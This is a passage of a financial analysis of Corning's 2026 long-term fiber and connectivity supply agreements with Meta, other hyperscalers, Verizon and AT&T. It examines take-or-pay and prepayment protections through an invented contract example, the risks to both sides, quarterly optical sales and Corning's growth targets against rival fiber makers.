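Weeks ran Corning's optical fiber business during the boom. He told CNBC that the lesson of the crash was that "it wasn't enough to do great innovations". On the January 28, 2026 call with analysts, he said Corning was trying to share the cost and risk of its expansions with customers. He and Schlesinger described several ways to do this but did not say which ones Meta had accepted.

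A prepayment is money a customer pays before delivery, often to help fund new capacity. It reduces how much the supplier has to invest or borrow. According to Corning's 2025 annual report, most of its customer deposits were non-refundable and gave customers rights to products under agreements generally lasting up to 10 years. A customer that abandons such an agreement can lose its deposit.

Weeks also mentioned refundable down payments, which customers get back through "a take or pay mechanism" or another part of the contract. He did not explain the mechanism. A customer might recover its down payment gradually as it buys the agreed quantity, and lose the rest if it stops buying.

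Under a take-or-pay term, the buyer owes the minimum even if it doesn't take the product, but the seller must still make the product available. Converge Digest's *Corning Delivers Record 2025 Results, Raises Springboard Growth Targets* (2026) summarized the managers as describing "take-or-pay style commitments" in general. But according to AlphaStreet's transcript, Weeks used the term only once, while explaining how a customer might recover a down payment.

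The managers' broadest phrase was "stringent long-term customer commitments". This could mean take-or-pay, a promise to buy a fixed share of the customer's fiber from Corning, or a cancellation fee. These would give Corning very different protection. For example, a customer that promises to buy half its fiber from Corning can still buy very little if it stops building.

The protection covers only part of Corning's optical business. Weeks said he wanted assured revenue for capacity dedicated to very fast-growing customers, and that Corning would serve its established telecom customers as before. Orders from those telecom customers collapsed in 2001.

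### The precedents in display glass and phones

Weeks compared the new agreements with Corning's "extremely successful" Gen 10.5 contracts in display glass. Gen 10.5 sheets measure about 3 meters by 3.4 meters, and panel makers cut them into screens for large televisions. They are hard to transport, so Corning makes them close to its customers' factories. Neither side can easily replace the other, which gives both a reason to keep to the contract.

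He gave no terms for those contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their success came from prepayments or minimum purchases. The display business as a whole has been steady, with a net margin of around 25 percent over five years. But it sells into a mature market, where the number of televisions changes slowly from year to year, while AI construction could change much faster.

The other precedent is Apple's $2.5 billion commitment of August 2025, under which Corning makes all the cover glass for the iPhone and Apple Watch at its plant in Harrodsburg, Kentucky. In its results that October, Corning (2025) said the commitment added to its growth opportunity. Apple sells a new phone every year, so its needs are easier to predict than Meta's. But because Corning makes all of Apple's cover glass, it would make less if Apple sold fewer phones. How well the commitment protects Corning therefore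 depends on how much of the $2.5 billion Apple owes regardless of its sales.

Corning can sell fiber to other customers more easily than television or phone glass, because it can ship fiber anywhere and many buyers use the same types. A glass plant next to a television factory has few other customers within reach, and phone glass has to fit a particular phone.

### An invented contract

The numbers in this example are invented. A supplier builds a plant for $500 million to make cable for one buyer. The buyer prepays $200 million, so the supplier has $300 million of its own money at risk. The buyer plans to buy $1.2 billion of cable a year for five years and promises to pay for at least 80 percent of it, or $960 million a year.

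The buyer then needs only half the cable. The supplier would receive $600 million a year without the minimum, but receives $960 million with it. The buyer therefore absorbs $360 million of the $600 million shortfall from plan, and the supplier absorbs the other $240 million.

The effect on profit depends on whether the buyer collects the cable it has paid for. The table assumes that materials, energy and labor cost the supplier half the selling price.

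| One year of the invented contract | Buyer pays | Cost of making the cable | Left for the plant, other fixed costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer purchases as planned | $1,200 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Buyer needs half, with no minimum | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Buyer needs half but collects the full minimum | $960 million | $480 million | $480 million |
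| Buyer pays the minimum but collects only half the planned cable | $960 million | $300 million | $660 million |

If the buyer never collects the extra cable it must pay for, the supplier earns more than if the plan had succeeded, because it doesn't have to make that cable. For this reason, take-or-pay contracts in other industries, such as natural gas, often let the buyer collect the uncollected product in a later year.

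The supplier usually deducts the prepayment from later bills, so it is not additional income. If the deduction were $40 million a year for five years, a buyer that owed the $960 million minimum in one of those years would pay $920 million in cash. After three years, only $80 million of the prepayment would remain as protection.

A minimum purchase also protects Corning better than its workers. If Meta paid for cable it did not want, Corning would have the revenue but no reason to run the machines. The local incentive agreement partly protects the 132 jobs promised at Hickory, but not the much larger number Corning has projected across the state.

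### When the buyer renegotiates or cannot pay

The buyer in the example might ask the supplier to lower the minimum to 60 percent. The supplier would then receive $720 million a year, $240 million less than under the current minimum. It could refuse and go to court, but it might lose a large customer's future orders. It would more likely ask for something in return, such as a longer contract.

The two sides could also postpone some purchases. If the buyer paid for only $600 million of cable this year and added the remaining $360 million to a later year, the supplier would eventually receive all the money. But it would have to pay to maintain a partly idle plant in the meantime, and demand might still be low in the later year.

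Buyers have the most reason to renegotiate when prices fall. If the market price of cable dropped by half, the buyer could get cable that used to cost $960 million elsewhere for $480 million. A minimum set in dollars protects the supplier against this if the supplier enforces it, but with a minimum set in fiber miles and priced at the market rate, the buyer could take the full quantity and pay half as much.

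A bankruptcy would be worse. If the buyer failed before the supplier had deducted any of the prepayment, a non-refundable $200 million would cover about 11 weeks of minimum payments. The supplier would still have $300 million of its own money in a plant without a customer. It could sue for the missing payments, but suppliers without collateral usually recover only part of what a bankrupt customer owes them. If the prepayment was refundable, the buyer's other creditors might try to get it back.

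Meta is a far safer customer than the telecom companies of 2001. Its revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate, purchases of $1.2 billion a year would be about half a percent of its annual revenue. Meta is therefore more likely to renegotiate the agreement than to fail to pay. Young AI companies that depend on outside investors could not offer Corning the same security.

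### What could still go wrong for Corning

Corning's hyperscaler business depends on a few companies, so losing one would hurt sales. Having more of them would offer limited protection, because customers in the same industry can all cut spending at once. Corning's telecom customers did so in 2002, when no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its sales. If demand for AI disappoints, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are also likely to cut back together, and Corning could not easily offer Meta's unused capacity to the others.

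Weeks told analysts that some of Corning's 2026 capital spending was for the Meta agreement, but he expected agreements like it to have little financial effect before 2027. A slump in 2027 would come after Corning had paid for much of the new equipment but before it had earned much from it, which is when prepayments are most useful.

A change in technology could also reduce demand for fiber, even if AI spending continued. Meta would need fewer strands if it adopted four-core fiber or transceivers that use fewer fibers. Corning might offset some of the lost volume by charging more for the newer fiber.

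A delay in adopting optical fiber inside AI racks could also hurt Corning's investors. In March 2026, Corning's shares fell by as much as 7.1 percent in a day after the chief executive of chipmaker Broadcom played down near-term demand for optical fiber, according to MarketBeat's *Corning (NYSE:GLW) Shares Down 7.1%*. Corning's January growth plan included little revenue from fiber inside AI racks, so a delay would disappoint investors more than it would damage the plan.

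### The risks for Meta

Meta could end up paying for fiber and connectors it does not need, though the cost would be small by its standards. The $360 million of unwanted cable in the invented example is less than Meta's average daily capital spending in 2026. Meta could also store the cable for later sites, since glass fiber becomes outdated more slowly than GPUs. Connectors are more likely to become outdated because they have to match the transceivers.

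Price is a larger concern. A fixed-price contract would leave Meta paying more than its competitors if prices fall once new fiber capacity opens, but it would save Meta money if the shortage lasts.

Relying heavily on one supplier is also risky. Corning's Wilmington fiber plant, for example, is near a coast that hurricanes often hit. Once Meta has designed a building around Corning's cable and connectors, switching to a competitor's could mean changing panels and retraining crews. Under the published terms, Meta can reduce this risk by using a second supplier at some sites.

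If Meta has paid Corning in advance, it also depends on Corning's financial health. In 2002 three rating agencies cut Corning's debt below investment grade, and Corning warned that some customers might look for other suppliers as a result. Corning is in much better shape now. Schlesinger said its debt had an average of about 21 years left and that no large amount was due in any one year.

### Does 7 percent growth solve the problem?

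When CNBC asked about a possible slowdown, Weeks said demand for fiber had grown about 7 percent a year on average, "so we'll find a good use for it". Corning (2026) repeated the answer on its website.

The average of 7 percent a year is accurate. Corning's estimate for 2002 implies that the world used about 110 million kilometers of fiber in 2001. At 7 percent a year, that would grow to 110 × 1.07²⁵ ≈ 597 million kilometers in 2026, close to TrendForce's estimate of 577 million. But TrendForce's figure includes orders that factories could not fill. If we instead use the roughly 397 million kilometers that factories are expected to make this year, growth averaged a little over 5 percent a year.

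But the same 25 years include a year in which demand fell by half. After a fall like that, a market growing at 7 percent a year takes about 10 years to recover, and few factories can stay open that long without enough customers. Weeks told Stoller (2024), in *How the 173-year-old glassmaker behind Edison’s light bulb and iPhone screens became*, that Corning had been right in the 1990s about the need for fiber and "just off by a decade or two".

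Corning is also expanding much faster than 7 percent a year. It is adding more than 50 percent to its US fiber capacity under the Nvidia agreement and, according to Optics & Photonics News, plans to increase its US capacity for connectivity products tenfold. At 7 percent a year, demand would take six years to grow by 50 percent and 34 years to grow tenfold. The comparison is rough because Corning's US plants supply only part of the world market. One year's growth at 7 percent is about 40 million kilometers, three times what Meta's Hyperion site needs, but Corning's competitors are expanding to meet the same growth.

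The harm from a drop in data center orders depends partly on how long other buyers would take to replace them. If data centers use 20 percent of the world's fiber and cut their purchases by half, total demand falls by 10 percent. Other demand, growing at 7 percent a year, would make up the loss in a little under two years. If data centers use a third of the world's fiber, as TrendForce expects for 2027, the recovery would take more than three years. Both estimates assume that supply and demand start in balance. The current shortage would lessen the effect of the cuts, unless many of the unfilled orders are duplicates.

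Weeks's answer is fairly convincing for glass, because Corning can draw the same preforms into fiber for telecom companies. A drop in data center demand would probably leave it with spare capacity for only a few years. His answer is much weaker for the high-density cable and connectors that Meta is buying, which have fewer other uses, so the new building in Hickory is more exposed than the fiber plants.

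Growth in volume would not keep prices from falling. If prices returned to their 2025 level, fiber makers' revenue could drop sharply even with record sales volume.

### A more diversified company

Weeks also said that Corning has other, steadier businesses and is "built to withstand bad weather". Meta Marshall, a Morgan Stanley analyst, agreed that Corning could probably manage the volatility in fiber. She told CNBC that people would still need televisions, phones, cars and medicine vials.

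Corning depends less on fiber than it did in 2001, when telecommunications brought in nearly three quarters of its sales. In 2025, optical communications brought in 38 percent. Display glass and specialty materials, which include phone glass, together earned about $1.36 billion that year, more than the $1 billion from optical communications.

The growth of the AI business is reducing this protection. By the third quarter of 2026, optical products made up 47 percent of Corning's sales, while its solar business was losing money and sales of glass for screens and phones were shrinking. Glass sales were weak partly because high memory chip prices have made phones and computers more expensive. AI data centers use large amounts of memory, so a fall in AI spending could make those devices cheaper again and help Corning's glass business while its fiber sales fell.

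Weeks's third answer was that he was "not concerned about Meta being successful", because technical excellence and a willingness to invest in computing matter in the end. Weeks is a supplier talking about a major customer, and even if he is right, it is unclear how much fiber Meta will need. Meta could succeed with fewer data centers if its models became cheaper to run. It could also fail in AI and still pay Corning out of its advertising revenue. A binding minimum purchase would protect Corning better than confidence in Meta's strategy.

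Weeks has also underestimated demand. He told Stoller that he had expected to sell perhaps $50 million of glass for the iPhone, but the glass has since brought in more than $20 billion from Apple and other companies. He called getting the timing of an innovation right "almost impossible". That difficulty is a good reason to share the risk with customers, since Corning has to choose the size of a factory years before it knows the demand.

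### Doubts about AI spending in late 2026

Investors were already questioning Meta's spending before it signed with Corning. In October 2025, according to Ubirata Online, Meta's shares had their worst day in three years after the company announced ambitious AI spending without a clear plan for making money from it.

A year later, there was more reason for concern because Meta's spending had turned its free cash flow negative. Its revenue was still growing by 26 percent a year, so it could afford to build. But if that growth slowed, postponing data centers would be one of the quickest ways to restore its cash flow.

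Corning's shares fell about 1 percent on the day it reported third-quarter results in October, even though sales and earnings beat expectations. 中金在线's *AI需求强劲难掩非核心业务疲软* (2026) attributed the fall to a slightly weak forecast for the next quarter and to worries about whether spending on AI infrastructure would last.

Morgan Stanley raised its earnings forecasts for Corning after the results but cut its price target from $165 to $155, saying investors had become less willing to pay high multiples of earnings for AI-related companies. Bernstein set a target of $140 and was cautious about Corning's long-term goals, partly because it thought the share price already reflected much of the good news about fiber. Both rated the shares neutral.

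Morgan Stanley expected Corning's sales to grow by about 20 percent in 2027, and Bernstein expected sales to data centers and other enterprise customers to grow by 51 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. Both banks were cautious mostly about how much investors should pay for that growth. Bernstein thought Corning's shares would fall relatively little if investors became less optimistic about AI. The shares' drop in March, after one remark by another company's chief executive, suggests they could be more sensitive than Bernstein thought.

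Morgan Stanley saw Corning's customer agreements as an important protection. It said that long-term agreements supported most of the company's capital spending for growth, and that customer deposits had added $639 million to operating cash flow so far in 2026. This was nearly a third of Corning's free cash flow of just over $2 billion. In a slump, the same arrangement would strain Corning's cash, because new deposits would stop coming in while the company still had to make and deliver products that customers had already paid for.

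## Corning's agreements with other customers and its results in 2026

Telecom companies had been making multiyear commitments to Corning since at least 2017, and other technology companies followed Meta within months. The table lists the main agreements for optical products.

| Customer | Announced | Published value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | April 2017 | At least $1.05 billion over three years | Fiber, cable and connectors |
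| Lumen | August 2024 | 10% of Corning's fiber capacity for two years | Dense cable between data centers |
| AT&T | October 2024 | More than $1 billion | Fiber, cable and connectivity products for broadband |
| Microsoft | September 2025 | None | Hollow-core fiber |
| Meta | January 2026 | Up to $6 billion | Fiber, cable and connectivity products for US data centers |
| Two unnamed hyperscalers | April 2026 | Each similar to Meta's | Not published |
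| Nvidia | May 2026 | None for purchases; $500 million invested in Corning | Three new plants and more US capacity |
| Amazon | June 2026 | "Multibillion-dollar" | Fiber, cable and connectivity products for US data centers |
| Verizon | September 2026 | More than $2 billion | Fiber and connectivity products, 2027 to 2032 |
| AT&T | September 2026 | More than $3 billion | Fiber |
| Two unnamed customers | Third quarter of 2026 | Each "multibillion-dollar" | Not published |

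These amounts can't be added up because Verizon's 2017 figure was a minimum, Meta's is a maximum, and Lumen reserved a share of capacity instead of naming a sum. Meta's $6 billion is the largest number in the table, but another customer may have promised to buy more.

### Before Meta

Corning's 2024 agreement with the telecom company Lumen was an early sign of AI demand for fiber. Lumen wanted to link AI data centers over long distances, and it chose a Corning cable that fits at least twice as many strands into an existing conduit.

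AT&T's agreement that October had the more traditional aim of bringing fiber to more homes and businesses. Corning (2024) called AT&T its largest customer and said it had "preferential volume status" for connectivity products. AT&T was therefore probably one of the two unnamed customers that accounted for 28 percent of Corning's optical sales in 2025. If so, the other may or may not have been Meta.

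Corning also agreed to manufacture hollow-core fiber using a design that Microsoft owns. Light moves almost 50 percent faster in this fiber than in glass. The companies did not disclose the value of the agreement or the quantity of fiber, and hollow-core fiber is still a small product compared with ordinary fiber.

### Two unnamed hyperscalers, Nvidia and Amazon

On April 28, 2026, Corning announced agreements with two more hyperscalers, "similar in size and duration" to Meta's. Weeks declined to name them and, according to MarketBeat, said Corning lets customers decide when and where to make announcements. If both agreements have the same ceiling as Meta's, the three together are worth up to $18 billion. Over five years, that would average $3.6 billion a year, almost twice Corning's sales to all hyperscalers in 2025.

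In May, Nvidia and Corning announced a partnership under which Corning plans to increase its US fiber and connectivity capacity. Corning will build three plants in North Carolina and Texas, creating more than 3,000 jobs. The companies did not say how much Nvidia would buy. Nvidia mostly sells chips to the companies that run data centers, and the new capacity is meant for hyperscale sites that use those chips. Some of the output could therefore go to Meta or Amazon, and the same sale might count toward more than one of these announcements.

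Nvidia also invested $500 million in Corning, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon signs $2 billion-plus deal with Corning to supply fiber*. This matches the $500 million in warrant proceeds that Corning (2026) reported for the second quarter. Nvidia is therefore the most likely source of the $1.0 billion deposit that Corning received that quarter from an unnamed customer, which also got warrants. The customer could also be Amazon, which has often taken warrants from its suppliers.

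Amazon announced its agreement on June 8. The money will help Corning expand its North Carolina factories, creating hundreds of construction jobs in addition to the 1,000 permanent ones. Corning (2026) said the deal also includes a training program in fiber optics and fusion splicing (joining two fibers by melting their ends together). As in Meta's agreement, the products are for data centers across the United States, but Amazon did not publish even a maximum value.

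Amazon could be one of the two hyperscalers from April, though neither company has confirmed it. The Amazon announcement came six weeks later, which would fit Weeks's policy of letting customers choose when to announce, and its description of the agreement as "multibillion-dollar" is consistent with a deal of Meta's size. However, Corning listed the agreement among its second-quarter news without connecting it to the earlier pair. Nvidia is less likely, since it isn't usually counted as a hyperscaler and its agreement centers on new plants. Corning has signed nine large optical agreements in 2026 if none of the announcements overlap, and eight if Amazon was one of the pair.

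### Verizon and AT&T in September

Corning signed four more multibillion-dollar agreements in the third quarter. Two were with Verizon and AT&T, and it has not named the other customers.

Verizon's agreement starts in 2027 and runs through 2032, two years after Meta's payments end. Verizon will use the products to connect homes, cell towers and data centers. The $2 billion figure appears only in Fierce Network's headline, and the article itself calls the deal "multi-billion". At $2 billion over six years, Verizon would spend about $333 million a year, slightly less than the $350 million a year it promised in 2017. The new agreement may be worth considerably more, but at $2 billion it would do more to secure Verizon's supply than to add to Corning's growth.

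AT&T's commitment grew much more, from over $1 billion in 2024 to over $3 billion in the agreement of September 29. Higher fiber prices may explain part of the increase, and the second agreement may last longer. Holloway (2026) reported in *Corning wins over $3bn AT&T fiber deal on data demand* that Corning's shares rose on the news. They were up 3.1 percent at $156.24 that morning, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Corning Q3 2026* (2026), and 41 percent above their close on the day of the Meta announcement.

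These telecom agreements only partly reduce Corning's dependence on hyperscalers, because some of Verizon's demand for fiber comes from them. Verizon is laying dense cable on long routes to connect data centers for Amazon and others. It has also signed a contract worth well over $1 billion to let Google use its dark fiber, meaning installed strands that the customer lights with its own equipment. If AI companies stopped building data centers, Verizon would need less fiber for those routes. Its plan to reach 40 to 50 million homes and businesses with broadband depends much less on AI.

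### Optical sales by quarter

Corning's optical sales reached $6.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The table's figures for the first two quarters come from Corning's own results. The third-quarter figures come from *康宁Q3核心销售额同比增长19%，光通信强劲增长44%，上调Q4销售指引至52亿-53亿美元*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

| 2026 | Optical sales | Growth over a year | Growth over the previous quarter | Enterprise growth over a year | Net margin |
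|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $1.85 billion | 36% | 9% | 36% | 21% |
| Second quarter | $2.07 billion | 32% | 12% | 65% | 21% |
| Third quarter | $2.38 billion | 44% | 15% | 84% | 22% |

Third-quarter optical sales of $2,379 million are 44 percent higher than the $1,652 million Corning (2026) reported in its January release for the third quarter of 2025, which agrees with the stated growth rate. The same release implies a net margin of 18 percent for the last quarter of 2025, so optical products have become more profitable as their sales have grown. Higher prices, newer products and busier factories could all have contributed.

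Corning's core sales rose 19 percent to $5.08 billion in the third quarter, slightly above analysts' forecasts. Optical products accounted for about nine tenths of the growth. 24/7 Wall St. reported that revenue had missed expectations by 3.5 percent, but this was probably a mistake. It compared sales under standard accounting rules, $4.86 billion, with a forecast of $5.03 billion that was almost certainly for core sales.

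Sales to telecom carriers grew much more slowly than total optical sales after the first quarter. Enterprise sales were about $825 million in the third quarter of 2025, based on an annual rate of about $3.3 billion. An 84 percent increase brought them to about $1.5 billion a year later, almost two thirds of optical sales. That leaves around $860 million for carriers, about 4 percent more than a year earlier. A similar estimate for the second quarter shows almost no growth in carrier sales, which had risen 36 percent in the first quarter.

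Corning may have been directing scarce capacity to data center products, which would also help explain why Verizon and AT&T wanted long agreements by September. But telecom companies may instead have ordered less in those months, and Corning has not published enough detail to show which happened.

Sales of Corning's products for generative AI more than doubled in the third quarter. Weeks said they had grown faster than GPU shipments because customers were adopting Corning's new products more quickly. Sales would outpace GPU shipments if each new GPU needed more fiber and connectors, but also if prices rose or customers stocked up during the shortage.

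### How much of the growth came from Meta's agreement?

The Meta agreement probably accounts for little of Corning's 2026 results. Corning does not report sales by contract, so nobody outside the two companies can give an exact figure. But in January, Weeks expected the other agreements of Meta's size to start affecting results only in 2027, and Meta's also depends on capacity that Corning is still building.

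Growth in Meta's purchases probably accounts for well under 30 percent of the $1.7 billion rise in Corning's optical sales in the first nine months of 2026. If Meta had bought at the full average rate of $1.2 billion a year from January, it would have spent $900 million in that time. About $375 million of that would be business Corning already had if Meta had previously been buying just under $500 million a year, as Shay Boloor's estimate may imply. The remaining $525 million is about 30 percent of the rise. This is a rough upper limit, because deliveries should be larger in the later years, when the new lines are running.

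The timing of the growth doesn't suggest that Meta caused it either. Enterprise sales grew 61 percent in 2025, before the agreement, and growth slowed to 36 percent in the quarter when Corning announced it. Growth then sped up in the spring and summer, before the Hickory building could have contributed. Corning must have used existing factories to meet most of the extra demand, for several customers at once.

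Enterprise sales have also grown, making Meta's agreement smaller by comparison. At the third-quarter pace, they would reach about $6 billion a year. Meta's maximum purchases, averaged per year, would be a fifth of that total, compared with more than a third of enterprise sales in 2025.

Meta may have had more influence on other buyers. The agreement showed Meta's competitors that a large customer was reserving Corning's newest products for years to come, which gave them a reason to do the same. But Weeks was already negotiating similar agreements in January, so some of those deals would have followed anyway.

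### Capital spending and the plan for $40 billion

Corning has invested more each quarter as it has signed more agreements. In January it planned to spend $1.7 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. It spent $754 million in the first half and over $500 million in the third quarter. Another quarter at that pace would bring the year's total to more than $1.75 billion, slightly above the plan.

Even so, that would be only about 9 percent of Corning's expected sales for 2026, far below the 29 percent of 2001.

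Customers have also provided much of the money for Corning's capital spending. In the first half of 2026, customer deposits and government incentives added $709 million to Corning's cash flow, and the warrants brought in $500 million. Together, these amounts exceeded the company's capital spending by more than $450 million. The warrants could reduce existing shareholders' percentage stake in the company.

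The spending supports Springboard, the growth plan that Corning launched in late 2023, which sets targets for annualized sales (one quarter's sales multiplied by four). Corning started from about $13 billion. In January 2026, its internal plan was to add $11 billion by the end of 2028, for a total of roughly $24 billion. In May, it raised the 2028 target to $30 billion and added a target of $40 billion by the end of 2030.

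Alongside these internal targets, Corning gave investors more cautious ones of $27 billion for 2028 and $35 billion for 2030. The 2028 figure is still higher than the internal target from January.

| End of year | Internal target | Cautious target | Yearly growth needed from $20 billion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $30 billion | $27 billion | 22% or 16% |
| 2030 | $40 billion | $35 billion | 19% or 15% |

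If Corning meets its target of $20 billion, its sales will have grown about 15 percent a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026. It would have to keep up that pace for four more years to meet its cautious plan for 2030, and grow faster to meet its internal plan.

Corning reached the 2026 target early. Its third-quarter core sales of $5.08 billion equal an annual rate of $20.3 billion, and its fourth-quarter forecast of $5.2 billion to $5.3 billion would bring that rate to around $21 billion.

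Corning's target of $40 billion in annual sales in 2030 is much harder to judge. It wants solar sales to exceed $3 billion, about $1.3 billion more than their current annual rate. If solar reached $3 billion and the other businesses stayed the same size, optical sales would have to rise from $9.5 billion a year to about $28 billion. The Meta agreement and the two from April would bring in at most about $3.6 billion a year if they all last five years, and some of that replaces existing orders. Amazon, Nvidia and the four third-quarter customers could add a great deal, but the published terms are too vague to show that they would make up the difference. The plan probably relies on agreements Corning has not yet signed, and perhaps on fiber inside AI racks.

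Schlesinger repeated the $40 billion target when Corning reported its third-quarter results in October. Corning was scheduled to appear before investors again on December 1 at UBS's technology and AI conference.

### How rival fiber makers are expanding

Corning's competitors are pursuing the same customers. Fujikura of Japan, which makes dense ribbon cable for data centers, is adding a plant at its Sakura site near Tokyo. Italy's Prysmian is hiring in the same North Carolina county as Corning, and in 2025 it bought the American connectivity company Channell for about $950 million. That August, Amphenol agreed to pay $10.5 billion for CommScope's cabling and connectivity business. Acquisitions give Prysmian and Amphenol factories and customers immediately, but unlike Corning's new plants, they don't add to the industry's capacity.

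Chinese makers are concentrating on preforms. Their new capacity should open in late 2027 and 2028, when Corning expects its large agreements to build up. The extra fiber could lower world prices even if little of it reaches the United States.

Corning appears less exposed to those prices than its Chinese rivals. YOFC's net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, while Corning's optical profit rose by 77 to 93 percent in each quarter. YOFC started from a low base, which exaggerates the difference. But Corning sells much of its fiber inside finished cables and assemblies, often under long agreements, so its prices have probably risen less than the market's. They should also fall less if the new Chinese capacity ends the shortage, provided customers keep to their contracts.
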